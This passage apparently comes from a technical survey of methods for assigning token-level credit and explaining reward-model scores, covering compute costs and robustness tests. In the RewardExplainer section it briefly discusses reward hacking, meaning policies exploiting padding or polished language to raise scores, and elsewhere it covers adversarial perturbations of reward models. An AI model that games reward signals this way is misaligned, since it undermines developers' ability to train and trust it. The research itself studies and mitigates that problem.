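Matteson used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and chose tokens where the model's top candidate was less than about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. The model wrote several endings after the original token and several after its best alternative. The credit estimate was the difference in the share of correct final answers, so the experiment involved no reward model. Matteson computed every estimate three times with the same random seeds:

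1. Resuming from the model's stored internal state.
2. Repeating the first pass, to measure how much the estimates vary anyway.
3. Clearing the stored state and sending the text back as a new prompt.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four endings per option. The first two rows below cover the 636 tokens with a non-zero credit in at least one pass. The last row covers tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, which some training methods would single out as critical.

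| Compared with the first pass | Repeated pass | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Credit changed sign, or moved to or from zero | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Credit changed from positive to negative or the reverse | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between the sets of critical tokens | 84% | 68% |

Across six settings and three models, the new prompt caused 14 to 28 percentage points more disagreement than the repeat. That range is somewhat inflated because it includes tokens whose credit was non-zero only after the new prompt. Among tokens with non-zero credit in the first pass, the difference was 7 to 21 points. Most of the changes were also small. With four endings, the estimate moves in steps of 0.25, so one ending that switches from right to wrong can turn a small positive credit into zero.

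The errors showed no clear bias, with an average shift of −0.011 and a confidence interval that includes zero, so results averaged over many tokens should be mostly safe. Selecting individual tokens is riskier, and the repeated pass shows that some of this risk remains no matter how one restarts the response. If each ending has an even chance of being correct, sampling error with only four endings per option gives the credit estimate a standard deviation of about 0.35, so reliable credit for single tokens requires many more endings, regardless of replay noise.

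Matteson then repeated the test on ten problems with software that fixes the order of arithmetic, and all three passes agreed exactly. This is strong evidence about the cause, although the study covers one dataset and one inference program. Matteson also develops a tool for saving a model's internal state, which is close to one of the paper's recommendations. However, the paper's preferred option is the fixed-order software, which other people wrote.

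With a reward model, credit would rarely be exactly zero, so fewer estimates would cross zero. But the endings would still diverge, and their scores would change. This should affect in-place resampling much less, because it doesn't regenerate the text after the replaced unit.

### Rewriting a response to reverse a preference

Studies that score fluent alternatives with reward models have mostly rewritten pieces of text larger than single tokens. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with two responses to one prompt and examine what would change the reward model's preference. For each of 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in the responses. It then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected response to be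 better, concentrating on those words.

The reward model scores the 30 rewrites. A worsened version of the preferred response reverses the preference if it scores below the original rejected response, and an improved version of the rejected response does so if it scores above the original preferred one. Jiang and colleagues call rewrites that reverse the preference counterfactuals and those that leave it unchanged semifactuals.

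Jiang and colleagues found at least one rewrite of the chosen response and one of the rejected response that reversed the preference in 69% of harmlessness comparisons and 80% of helpfulness comparisons. On HelpSteer2, which has much longer responses, the figure was 33%. Two simpler ways of generating rewrites reached 26% at most. They rarely improved a rejected response enough to win, which isn't surprising, because only Jiang and colleagues' method is designed to make chosen responses worse and rejected ones better.

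The share of rewrites that reverse the preference roughly measures how sensitive a reward model is to each attribute. One check of this measure compared three reward models, only one of which was trained on the harmlessness data. When GPT-4o worsened the preferred responses in that dataset, this model was most sensitive to harmlessness and related attributes, while the other two had quite different sensitivity rankings. The method also exposed some odd behaviour. For a question about betting on dog fights, the same model scored a refusal higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user.

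An attribute's reversal rate is a crude measure because it depends on how close the scores in the original pairs were. A rewrite that lowers the score by 2 reverses the preference if the responses were 1 point apart but not if they were 3 points apart. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a semifactual might even have moved the score in the opposite direction from the one intended. Measuring the change in score avoids both problems, and they do this when they look for typical examples.

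### Correcting for unintended changes

A language model asked to change one attribute often changes others, such as spelling or formatting, and those changes also affect the reward model's score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rewriting every response twice. The first rewrite switches the attribute and the second switches it back. The method then compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score.

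One example uses an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Researchers added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

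Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero, because neither has typos. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the vowel reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. In another test, with a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model, RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero even when the longer reviews in the data were mostly positive.

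The correction assumes that the unintended changes follow the same pattern in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. The second assumption rules out the kind of interaction that caused problems for single removals. If both hold, the average side effect is the same in both rewrites, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

The typo test is a favourable case because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting, but other attributes could be harder. If GPT-4o makes responses more polite when it makes them more helpful, but not when it makes them less helpful, RATE will count the value of politeness as part of helpfulness. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under certain assumptions, but don't claim that those assumptions always hold.

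Reber and colleagues compared RATE on real reward models with the simplest approach, which is to subtract the average score of responses without an attribute from the average score of those with it. The simple approach gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness. They suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, because long answers in the data may also be better in other ways.

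RATE estimates an average over many responses, so it can't explain why a particular response got its score. The average can also differ depending on whether the rewriter removes an attribute from responses that have it or adds it to responses that don't.

### Adding and removing a behaviour

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests both directions on individual responses. It trains a language model to read a pair of responses and describe, in a short phrase, behaviours that might explain why one scored higher, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". This removes the need for a fixed list of attributes.

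To test an explanation, a second language model finds short phrases in each response that show the behaviour or its absence. It then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He et al. also generate several explanations for each pair and train the explainer to prefer those that pass in both directions.

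The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests for three reward models, using 300 new pairs and three explanations per pair. The two RewardExplainer rows use the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o, writing freely | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
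| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 31.8 | 25.5 | 35.9 |
| RewardExplainer | 44.4 | 39.0 | 45.3 |

Training on the test results clearly helped, but more than half the explanations still failed in at least one direction. The tests are also easy to pass, because any change in the predicted direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests. The attributes from Jiang and colleagues passed both slightly less often than that. This may be because a broad attribute such as clarity often applies to both responses, so there is nothing specific to add or remove. The comparison also doesn't use Jiang and colleagues' own rewriting procedure or their reversal test, so it is weak evidence of how well their full method works.

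An edit that passes both tests can change the score, but the named behaviour may not be the reason. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the weaker response gives a confused account that mentions cattle having wings. To make it answer directly, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit made the response more direct, but it also made the correct answer much clearer. In another example, the score rose by 2.5 points when the rewriter added an invitation to specify the type of wave, but the rewriter also deleted an irrelevant question about the moon. Removing a similar invitation from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

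He and colleagues asked two language models to rate 50 pairs of edits, and the average rating was above 9 out of 10 for both additions and removals. One of the two models had also written the edits, but the other gave similar ratings. These ratings measure whether an edit looks minimal to a reader, and a reward model's score may still change a lot after an edit that looks minor. Rewriting twice, as RATE does, might remove some of the side effects, but RewardExplainer doesn't do this.

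The explanations helped He and colleagues identify behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving the answer, such as padding and overly polished language. They added these behaviours to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep scoring those responses below the preferred ones. On a benchmark of reward hacking, RM-Mistral's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

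### More fluent text, less precise credit

All three methods give the reward model complete, readable responses, which are closer to the text it was trained to score than responses with blanks. However, they lose most of the detail about which tokens deserve credit. A rewrite may change words throughout a response, and the difference in score reflects all the changes together. If a friendlier tone raises the score by 0.5 points, the comparison doesn't show how to divide those points among the tokens, so none of these methods directly provides a dense reward.

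Fluency can also make it harder to find changes that affect the model's output. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of altering a text to change a BERT classifier's output. Methods that used the classifier's internals to choose substitute words were good at changing the output. Newer methods based on large language models wrote more natural text but often left the output unchanged.

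The effect of changing an attribute is easier to trace to particular tokens when the rewrite is very small. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the weaker response consisted of the two words "FM system". Adding "According to the statement" and making "system" plural raised its score by 1.2 points. The added phrase probably accounts for most of the increase, since it makes up nearly all the new text, but the correction to "systems" could account for some of it.

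## How many reward-model calls each method needs

Any of these methods can explain a handful of responses in little computing time, but a training run has to score a new batch at every step. For a batch of 1,024 responses with 300 tokens each, ordinary training makes one reward-model call per response, or 1,024 in total. Removing each token in turn takes 300 × 1,024 = 307,200 additional calls.

Suppose the reward model scores 200 texts a second. Ordinary scoring then takes about 5 seconds per batch, while scoring the single-token removals takes about 26 minutes. Over 1,000 training steps, scoring the removals alone would take nearly 18 days.

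### Counting the altered texts

| Method | Texts per response | Texts per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 1 | 1,024 |
| Remove each sentence once | 12 | 12,288 |
| Quadratic approximation to Shapley values, sentences | about 144 | about 147,000 |
| Remove each token once | 300 | 307,200 |
| Mask random sets of tokens and fit a line, 1,000 texts | 1,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Resample each token, 10 substitutes | 3,000 | 3,072,000 |
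| Exact Shapley values, sentences | 4,096 | 4,194,304 |

The 144 is 12 squared and gives only the order of magnitude; the Owen values for 12 units in four groups of three, described in the section on SCAR, needed 208 texts. With 300 tokens as units, a quadratic method needs on the order of 90,000 texts per response, or 92 million per batch. Exact Shapley values would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ texts per response, which is too many for any hardware to score.

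Resampling multiplies the number of calls needed for single removals by the number of substitutes. With the 100 substitutes per word that Harbecke and Alt drew, the batch would need 30.7 million calls. But many draws would repeat, and the reward model has to score each distinct text only once. If the language model returns the original token 90% of the time, only about 10 of 100 draws produce a text that differs from the original.

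For mask-and-regress methods such as LIME, the analyst chooses the number of texts, and a smaller budget gives noisier scores. A line through 300 tokens has 301 unknowns, so it takes at least 301 texts to fit without further assumptions. Beyond that, if each text keeps a random half of the tokens and all texts count equally, the standard error of a token's score is roughly

2σ / √m,

where m is the number of texts and σ is the typical error of the additive formula. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many calls. With σ = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.03 for 1,000 texts and 0.014 for LIME's default of 5,000. If the 300 tokens together add 3 points to the score, the average token adds only 0.01, so even 5,000 texts can't separate an average token from zero. The same 3 points spread over 12 sentences average 0.25 each, which 1,000 texts can measure quite well.

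Single removals have no sampling noise of this kind, because the reward model gives essentially the same score for the same text. Koo and colleagues treat their LIME and SHAP scores as uncertain estimates. They give this as a reason for choosing the mixing weights with Bayesian optimisation, which tolerates noisy results.

### Larger units

Removing each of 12 sentences instead of each of 300 tokens cuts the number of single removals by a factor of 25, much as using phrases made SCAR faster to train. But everything inside a unit then shares one score, so if a sentence contains one false word, its low score doesn't show which word caused it.

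A two-stage search recovers some of this detail. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) measures how much each passage of a source document affects a language model's answer to a question. It first removes whole paragraphs, then removes single sentences within the paragraphs that had the largest effects. For our batch, one could remove each of the 12 sentences in turn, pick the two with the largest effects, and then remove each of the 50 tokens in those two sentences. This takes 62 calls per response, about a fifth as many as removing every token individually.

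The search assumes that removing a group has about the same effect as the sum of its members' separate effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two in one dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. But their experiments involved no reward model, and answers to factual questions often depend on only a few passages, while the score for a long response could depend on many parts of it. If two sentences make the same point, removing either may barely change the score, and the search would then discard both without testing their tokens.

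### Reusing the text before the change

Most reward models process text from left to right. At each layer, they compute a key vector and a value vector for every token and use them to process later tokens. These vectors depend only on the token itself and the text before it. If an analyst replaces token 200, the vectors for tokens 1 to 199 stay the same, so the model can reuse them and start computing at token 200.

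Without this reuse, replacing each of a response's 300 tokens in turn means processing 300 × 300 = 90,000 token positions. With reuse, the first replacement still takes 300 positions, the second takes 299, and so on down to 1, for a total of 45,150. The number of calls is unchanged, but the computation falls by about half. Counting the prompt makes the saving larger, because the prompt never changes. With a 200-token prompt, the total falls from 150,000 positions to 45,150, a reduction of 70%.

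Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, compared with 2 times in theory. The results should be identical apart from rounding.

Reusing computation from a shared opening helps much less with random masks, which usually change something near the start. With LIME's mask sampling, the first removed token in a 300-token response is on average around the fifth, so there is almost nothing to reuse except the prompt. Reuse helps more with exact Shapley values because many coalitions share the same opening sentences. Visiting the 4,096 coalitions of 12 sentences in a suitable order would cut the number of sentences to process from 49,152 to 8,190, which is still equivalent to about 680 full passes over each response.

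Storing results from earlier training steps saves very few reward-model calls. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, fewer than 1% of responses matched a stored one, because the policy generates new responses at every step. But an auditor with a fixed set of responses can compute each attribution once and reuse it.

### Batching, skipping and smaller models

Batching sends many altered texts through the model at once. It uses the hardware more fully without changing the number of calls or the amount of arithmetic. With OAR, the method of Li and colleagues from the section on null tokens, policy updates took 18.7 times as long as with plain GRPO when masked texts were processed one at a time, and 4.2 times as long when they were batched.

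Batching uses more memory and causes the rounding differences behind the replay noise that Matteson measured. These differences are tiny compared with a whole response's score but could matter for a single token. Many developers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. If the reward model outputs its scores in that format, an average token's effect of 0.01 can disappear. Computing at least the final score in a more precise format reduces this problem.

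Attributing only a quarter of the batch would cut single-token removals from 307,200 to 76,800. The remaining responses would get the ordinary reward, so the policy would learn less from them. Skipping attribution loses nothing when rewards are simply right or wrong and every response to a prompt is wrong, because GRPO and its variants then give all of them an advantage of zero, and token weights can't change the update. *Beyond Uniform Credit* lists skipping these groups as a possible way to reduce computation. Exact ties are rare with a reward model's continuous scores, so a trainer would have to skip responses close to their group's average instead and accept learning slightly less from them.

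A smaller model can also replace the full one. Liu and colleagues found that removal effects computed with an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, and that the correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. By combining smaller models with reuse and two-stage searches, they achieved speedups of more than 300 times, although the faster settings matched the large model's attributions less closely. Applying this to reward models would require a small reward model that responds to the same features as the large one. Two reward models can prefer the same response for different reasons, so one would have to check on a sample that they respond to the same features.

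### One backward pass instead of 300 calls

The gradient estimate behind P2T uses no altered texts. If the reward model gives one score per response, the batch needs 1,024 forward passes and 1,024 backward passes. Ordinary scoring already requires the forward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the extra work equals about 2,048 ordinary calls, compared with 307,200 for exact removal. The gradient estimate also needs more memory, because the model has to keep its intermediate results until the backward pass finishes.

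With a process reward model, each step has its own score, so a 12-step response needs 12 gradients. Each can be limited to the tokens of its own step, which keeps the total close to one full backward pass but introduces the approximation error described in the section on P2T. Wu and colleagues report that training with P2T took a quarter to a third as many training steps to match the best test accuracy of training on final answers alone. If that holds more widely, the compute saved in training could easily exceed the compute used by the backward passes.

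### RED: every prefix in one pass

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, which became an EMNLP conference paper in 2025, get token rewards from the forward pass that ordinary scoring already requires. They apply the reward model's scoring layer at every token, not just the last, which gives a score for every prefix of the response. Token t then receives the change in score when it joins the text:

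credit of token t = r(x, y₁ … y_t) − r(x, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

These credits sum to the full response's score minus the score of the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel. The batch needs no calls beyond the original 1,024.

RED is so much faster than occlusion because it measures something different. Both texts in its formula end at or just before token t, so they leave out all the later text, whereas occlusion leaves out only one token.

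Li and colleagues use the question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" The response "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse" scores 0.8, and "Yes" gets the largest share of that score. The table adds three invented scores to show why the occlusion score for "Yes" could be very different from its share. They are 0 for the prompt alone, 0.5 for "Yes" alone, and 0.75 for the sentence without "Yes".

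| Unit | RED's comparison | RED's credit | Removal's comparison | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Rest of the sentence | 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 |

RED gives "Yes" most of the credit because that word settles the answer when the policy writes it. Deleting "Yes" from the finished response hardly changes the score, because the rest of the sentence gives the same answer. RED and deletion agree only on the last unit, because there is no later text to remove.

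RED is arguably better suited to training than removal is, because the policy chooses each token before it has written the rest. If each prefix score accurately predicted the final score, RED would assign the same credit as sampling new endings, described in the previous section, without generating any. But ordinary reward models aren't trained to make such predictions. Even with accurate prefix scores, RED is a poor substitute for removal when explaining a finished response's score.

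Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers to questions. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the model it started from. The last two columns give the trained policy's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Starting model | Reward, PPO | Reward, PPO with RED | GPT-4 wins–losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins–losses, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
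| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5%–31.5% | 59.5%–20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0%–25.5% | 44.5%–31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5%–22.0% | 33.5%–28.5% |

RED raised the reward-model score in all three cases, but GPT-4's judgments showed a clear improvement only for LLaMA-7B. For the two newer models, RED won and lost more comparisons, so its lead over the starting model barely changed. On Reddit summaries, RED again scored higher than plain PPO with every model, but GPT-4 preferred its summaries more often only with LLaMA-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, not with LLaMA3-8B. All the GPT-4 percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

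These results are much better than those of Hu and colleagues, who found that RED did far worse than plain GRPO, but the two papers used different training algorithms and reward models.

In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the normal spread of rewards within a response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat the sparse reward, so they conclude that even an imperfect division of the reward can work well. This is true for random errors, which average out over many responses, but the test doesn't cover consistent errors, such as always undervaluing opening sentences, which would mislead the policy in the same direction every time.

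### Masking with the policy as the scorer

Two studies from 2026 used masking during training on maths problems, but both ran the altered text through the policy instead of a reward model. They masked part of the reasoning in the policy's solution and measured how its probabilities for the final answer changed. The studies are useful evidence of how much compute masking needs, because processing an altered text takes a similar amount whichever model does it. They show much less about how well masking explains a reward model's scores, since they measure what the policy's answer depends on, whether or not that answer is correct.

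*Beyond Uniform Credit* masks up to 10 spans per solution, such as calculations and sentences, with padding tokens of the same length. This takes 5 to 10 forward passes per solution, whereas masking single tokens would take 200 to 500. Spans whose removal makes the answer much less likely get up to four times the normal weight in training, and the least important spans get half. The sign of the update still depends on whether the final answer was correct.

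The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, averaged over three runs. The plain method is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. "Inverted" means the least important spans got the most weight.

| Model | Plain | Masking | Random weights | Inverted | Extra training time for masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 32% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 43% |
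| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 74% |

The gains are about one point and were statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B. But masking beat both random and inverted weights on every model, so the weights probably contain some useful information. On a set of coding problems, masking brought no consistent benefit. The researchers suggest this is because a program's correctness depends on many parts at once. Their span detector also looked for arithmetic rather than loops or function calls.

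The timings explain the choice to mask spans instead of single tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B, each training step took about 86 seconds, including 36 seconds to mask an average of 5.8 spans per solution. At the same speed per pass, masking 300 single tokens per solution would take about 31 minutes per step, and the 500-step run would take about 11 days instead of 12 hours.

The researchers argue that faster learning can make up for the extra time, since masking reached the plain run's final accuracy after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps. This comparison may overstate masking's advantage, because the plain run could have come close to its final accuracy well before step 500. A fairer test would compare how long each method took to reach the same accuracy.

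*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* (OAR) masks single tokens and also tests a gradient estimate. The table adds a smaller model, training time, and a simpler method to the earlier comparison. The simpler method gives more weight to high-entropy tokens, where the policy was unsure what to write. Accuracy is averaged over maths benchmarks, with fewer benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

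| Source of token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 | 1.0 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 | – |
| Gradient estimate | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 | 1.4 |
| Exact masking, in batches | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 | 4.2 |

Exact masking is only 0.3 to 0.5 points more accurate than the gradient estimate but takes three times as long, so the gradient estimate is clearly the better choice for most training runs. Entropy, which is computed from the policy's own probabilities without any altered text, achieves between a quarter and just over half of exact masking's gain. KTAE, which looks for tokens that occur more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, needs no altered text either. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 59.0, which is better than entropy and almost as high as the gradient estimate.

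The time ratios may not carry over to other setups. They cover the policy-update phase, so a whole training run would slow down less if generating the responses takes much of the time. But 300 extra forward passes per response involve about 100 times the arithmetic of a normal update, far more than either measured ratio. Longer responses or busier hardware could raise the slowdown from exact masking well above 4.2 times.

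How OAR applied its token weights in training affected accuracy more than how precisely it measured token importance. OAR lowers the weight of tokens whose importance is below a threshold and raises the weight of those above it. With the gradient estimate on Qwen2.5-7B, a threshold of 0.3 gave 78.1% on the MATH-500 benchmark, while 0.7 gave 74.2%, below plain GRPO's 75.8%. On the same model and benchmark, exact masking scored 78.4% and the gradient estimate 78.7%.

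## How reward models score text with parts removed or changed

Extra reward-model calls are worth making only if the scores of altered texts contain usable information. Several studies have altered prompts or responses and recorded how the scores changed. Most were designed to test the robustness of reward models, not to assign credit, but their results help show which occlusion scores are worth examining.

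### Removing the question from a maths problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the input of reward models that judge solutions to maths problems. They sampled 32 solutions per question and measured the absolute difference between each solution's original score and its score after one of six changes:

- removing the question and keeping the solution
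- removing the first half of the solution's steps
- removing the second half of the steps
- removing all the steps and keeping only the final answer
- replacing the question with one from another problem
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones

With a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model from Skywork, removing the question generally changed the score least. Removing the second half of the steps often changed it more than removing the first half, and keeping only the final answer changed it most of the four cuts. Changing the numbers in the question affected the score more than removing the question, especially on GSM8K.

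Xu and colleagues also tested how well the altered scores identify good solutions in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N solutions and the reward model chooses one. The table shows the average percentage of correct choices on four maths benchmarks. One of the two Llama reward models is an outcome model, which judges whole solutions, and the other is a process model.

| Text given to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama outcome model, N = 8 | Llama process model, N = 8 |
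|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Unaltered | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(The last two figures for Skywork 7B are averages of the paper's benchmark scores, which don't quite match its printed averages of 64.5 and 64.7.)

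The Llama columns are more informative, because selection adds only two or three points with the Skywork models. The Llama models kept roughly three-quarters of the gain from selection when the question was removed, but lost all of it when given the wrong question. Removing the question lowered the outcome model's result on GSM8K from 74.7% to 68.6%, although Xu and colleagues call the loss from removing the question minor.

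If an analyst computed the question's occlusion score by deleting the whole question, the score would be small. This would show that the reward model can judge most solutions without the question, but not that it ignores the question or would fail to detect an answer to a different one. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, so deleting the question removes little information and creates no contradiction, whereas substituting a different question does create one. The same kind of redundancy gave repeated statements an occlusion score of zero in the first section.

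If the numbers in a question are changed, the original solution becomes wrong. A good reward model should then change its score, which requires using the question. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models mainly check whether a text is consistent and don't really understand the problem therefore seems too strong.

The result for the bare final answer is harder to interpret. The score changes a lot when the steps are removed, even though the answer stays the same. An occlusion study would give the missing steps most of the credit, but the reward model may score solutions without steps unreliably. The differences are also absolute, so we can't tell from them whether scores rose or fell.

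### Scoring unfinished solutions

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 258,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. They then cut new solutions off at every tenth of their length, scored each partial solution, and checked how well the scores predicted whether the final answer would be correct. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

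On complete solutions, the standard reward model reached an AUROC of 0.805 on GSM8K and 0.618 on MATH, a harder set. On partial solutions, its AUROC tended to rise as it received more text, but with some drops. At some points, cutting off the latest part of the solutions made the scores more accurate. Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models performed close to chance halfway through a response, which is consistent with this.

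AUROC compares solutions to different problems, which the Bradley-Terry loss never does, so it may understate how well the model ranks solutions to the same problem. But the model was also weak at this on MATH, where the solution it chose from 50 for each problem was correct 43.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% for a random choice.

Nath and colleagues then added a second training objective that makes the model's internal states at two points in a correct solution more similar, and states from correct and incorrect solutions less similar. This raised AUROC on complete solutions to 0.852 on GSM8K and 0.708 on MATH, and made accuracy on partial solutions steadier.

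It also affected what a partial score means. The new model's scores for unfinished solutions correlated at 0.98 or higher with a measure of how promising the solution looked. Nath and colleagues point out that a fragment can therefore score well because it is likely to lead to a good answer. They add that this may be undesirable in tasks such as creative writing, where unfinished text should score low. Deleting the conclusion of a promising solution might barely change this model's score, while a model that penalises incomplete text would give the conclusion a large occlusion score.

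### Ten perturbations and 26 reward models

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how much reward models differ in sensitivity to altered text. Five of its perturbations change the prompt by adding emphasis marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typos. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, writing a longer version, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or combining translation with a longer, formatted version.

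For each pair of responses, they computed the reward model's confidence in the better one, which is its Bradley-Terry probability of being preferred, before and after the perturbation. The effect size is

average fall in confidence / standard deviation of the falls.

If confidence falls by 0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size is 0.30. To test whether a fall could be due to chance, Zang and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the individual changes many times. If c of B random versions produce a test statistic at least as large as the one from the original data, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).

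The table shows effect sizes for five of the models on chat prompts. Positive numbers mean the model lost confidence in the better response.

| Reward model | Username in prompt | Synonyms | Longer responses | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.45 | −0.38 | 0.55 |
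| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.51 | 0.38 | −0.20 | 0.74 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | −0.16 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

The models differ a great deal. A meaningless username had an effect size of 0.51 on one model and almost no effect on another. Of the 26 models, four showed no significant loss of confidence under any perturbation, seven showed a significant loss only when the responses changed, and 15 showed significant losses from both kinds of change. Synonyms caused a significant loss in 20 models and translation in 22. Effects were smaller on maths and code than on chat and safety prompts.

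The significance marks call for some caution. The paper marks an effect of 0.109 as significant for one model but not an effect of 0.192 for another, perhaps because its correction for multiple tests depends on each model's other results.

Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, once on ordinary text and once with perturbed prompts and responses. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the perturbed policy did against the ordinary one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

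The effect size is of limited use for occlusion because it doesn't show how far individual scores move. If a perturbation lowers the scores of both responses by two points, confidence stays the same and the effect size is zero, even though an occlusion score would record a two-point change in each. Large changes in opposite directions also cancel when averaged over pairs.

### Edits that keep the meaning

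A reward model with no significant average loss can still reverse its preference on an individual example. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 is one of the four models with no significant average loss in *Reward Auditor*. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that developed P2T) changed a few words in a prompt and its two responses without altering the meaning, and this model reversed its preference.

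reWordBench applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. They range from paraphrases and typos to adversarial changes, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, and all of them lost accuracy. The best of the seven scalar models on the original test was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 transformations.

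In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which showed that the format was serving as a shortcut. A large occlusion score for the box would therefore be appropriate as an explanation but not as a dense reward, as with the flattering phrase in the first section.

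Wu and colleagues also report that some transformations changed the scores drastically but hardly reduced accuracy. Accuracy changes only when two responses swap order, so it doesn't capture most of the reward changes that affect occlusion scores.

Some of these score changes are justified. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reran the 28 transformations on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and notes that the more natural transformations may not preserve meaning perfectly. A paraphrase that loses a detail should probably score lower.

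### Changes in length and in the ending

Deleting a unit removes its content but also shortens the response. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Singhal and colleagues found a strong correlation between reward-model scores and length. Reber and colleagues' double rewrites suggest that the direct effect of length may be smaller than this correlation implies. *Reward Auditor* found that longer responses caused a significant loss of confidence in only four of the 26 models, but this doesn't show whether the direct effect is small, because the perturbation lengthens both responses and so largely cancels any bonus for length.

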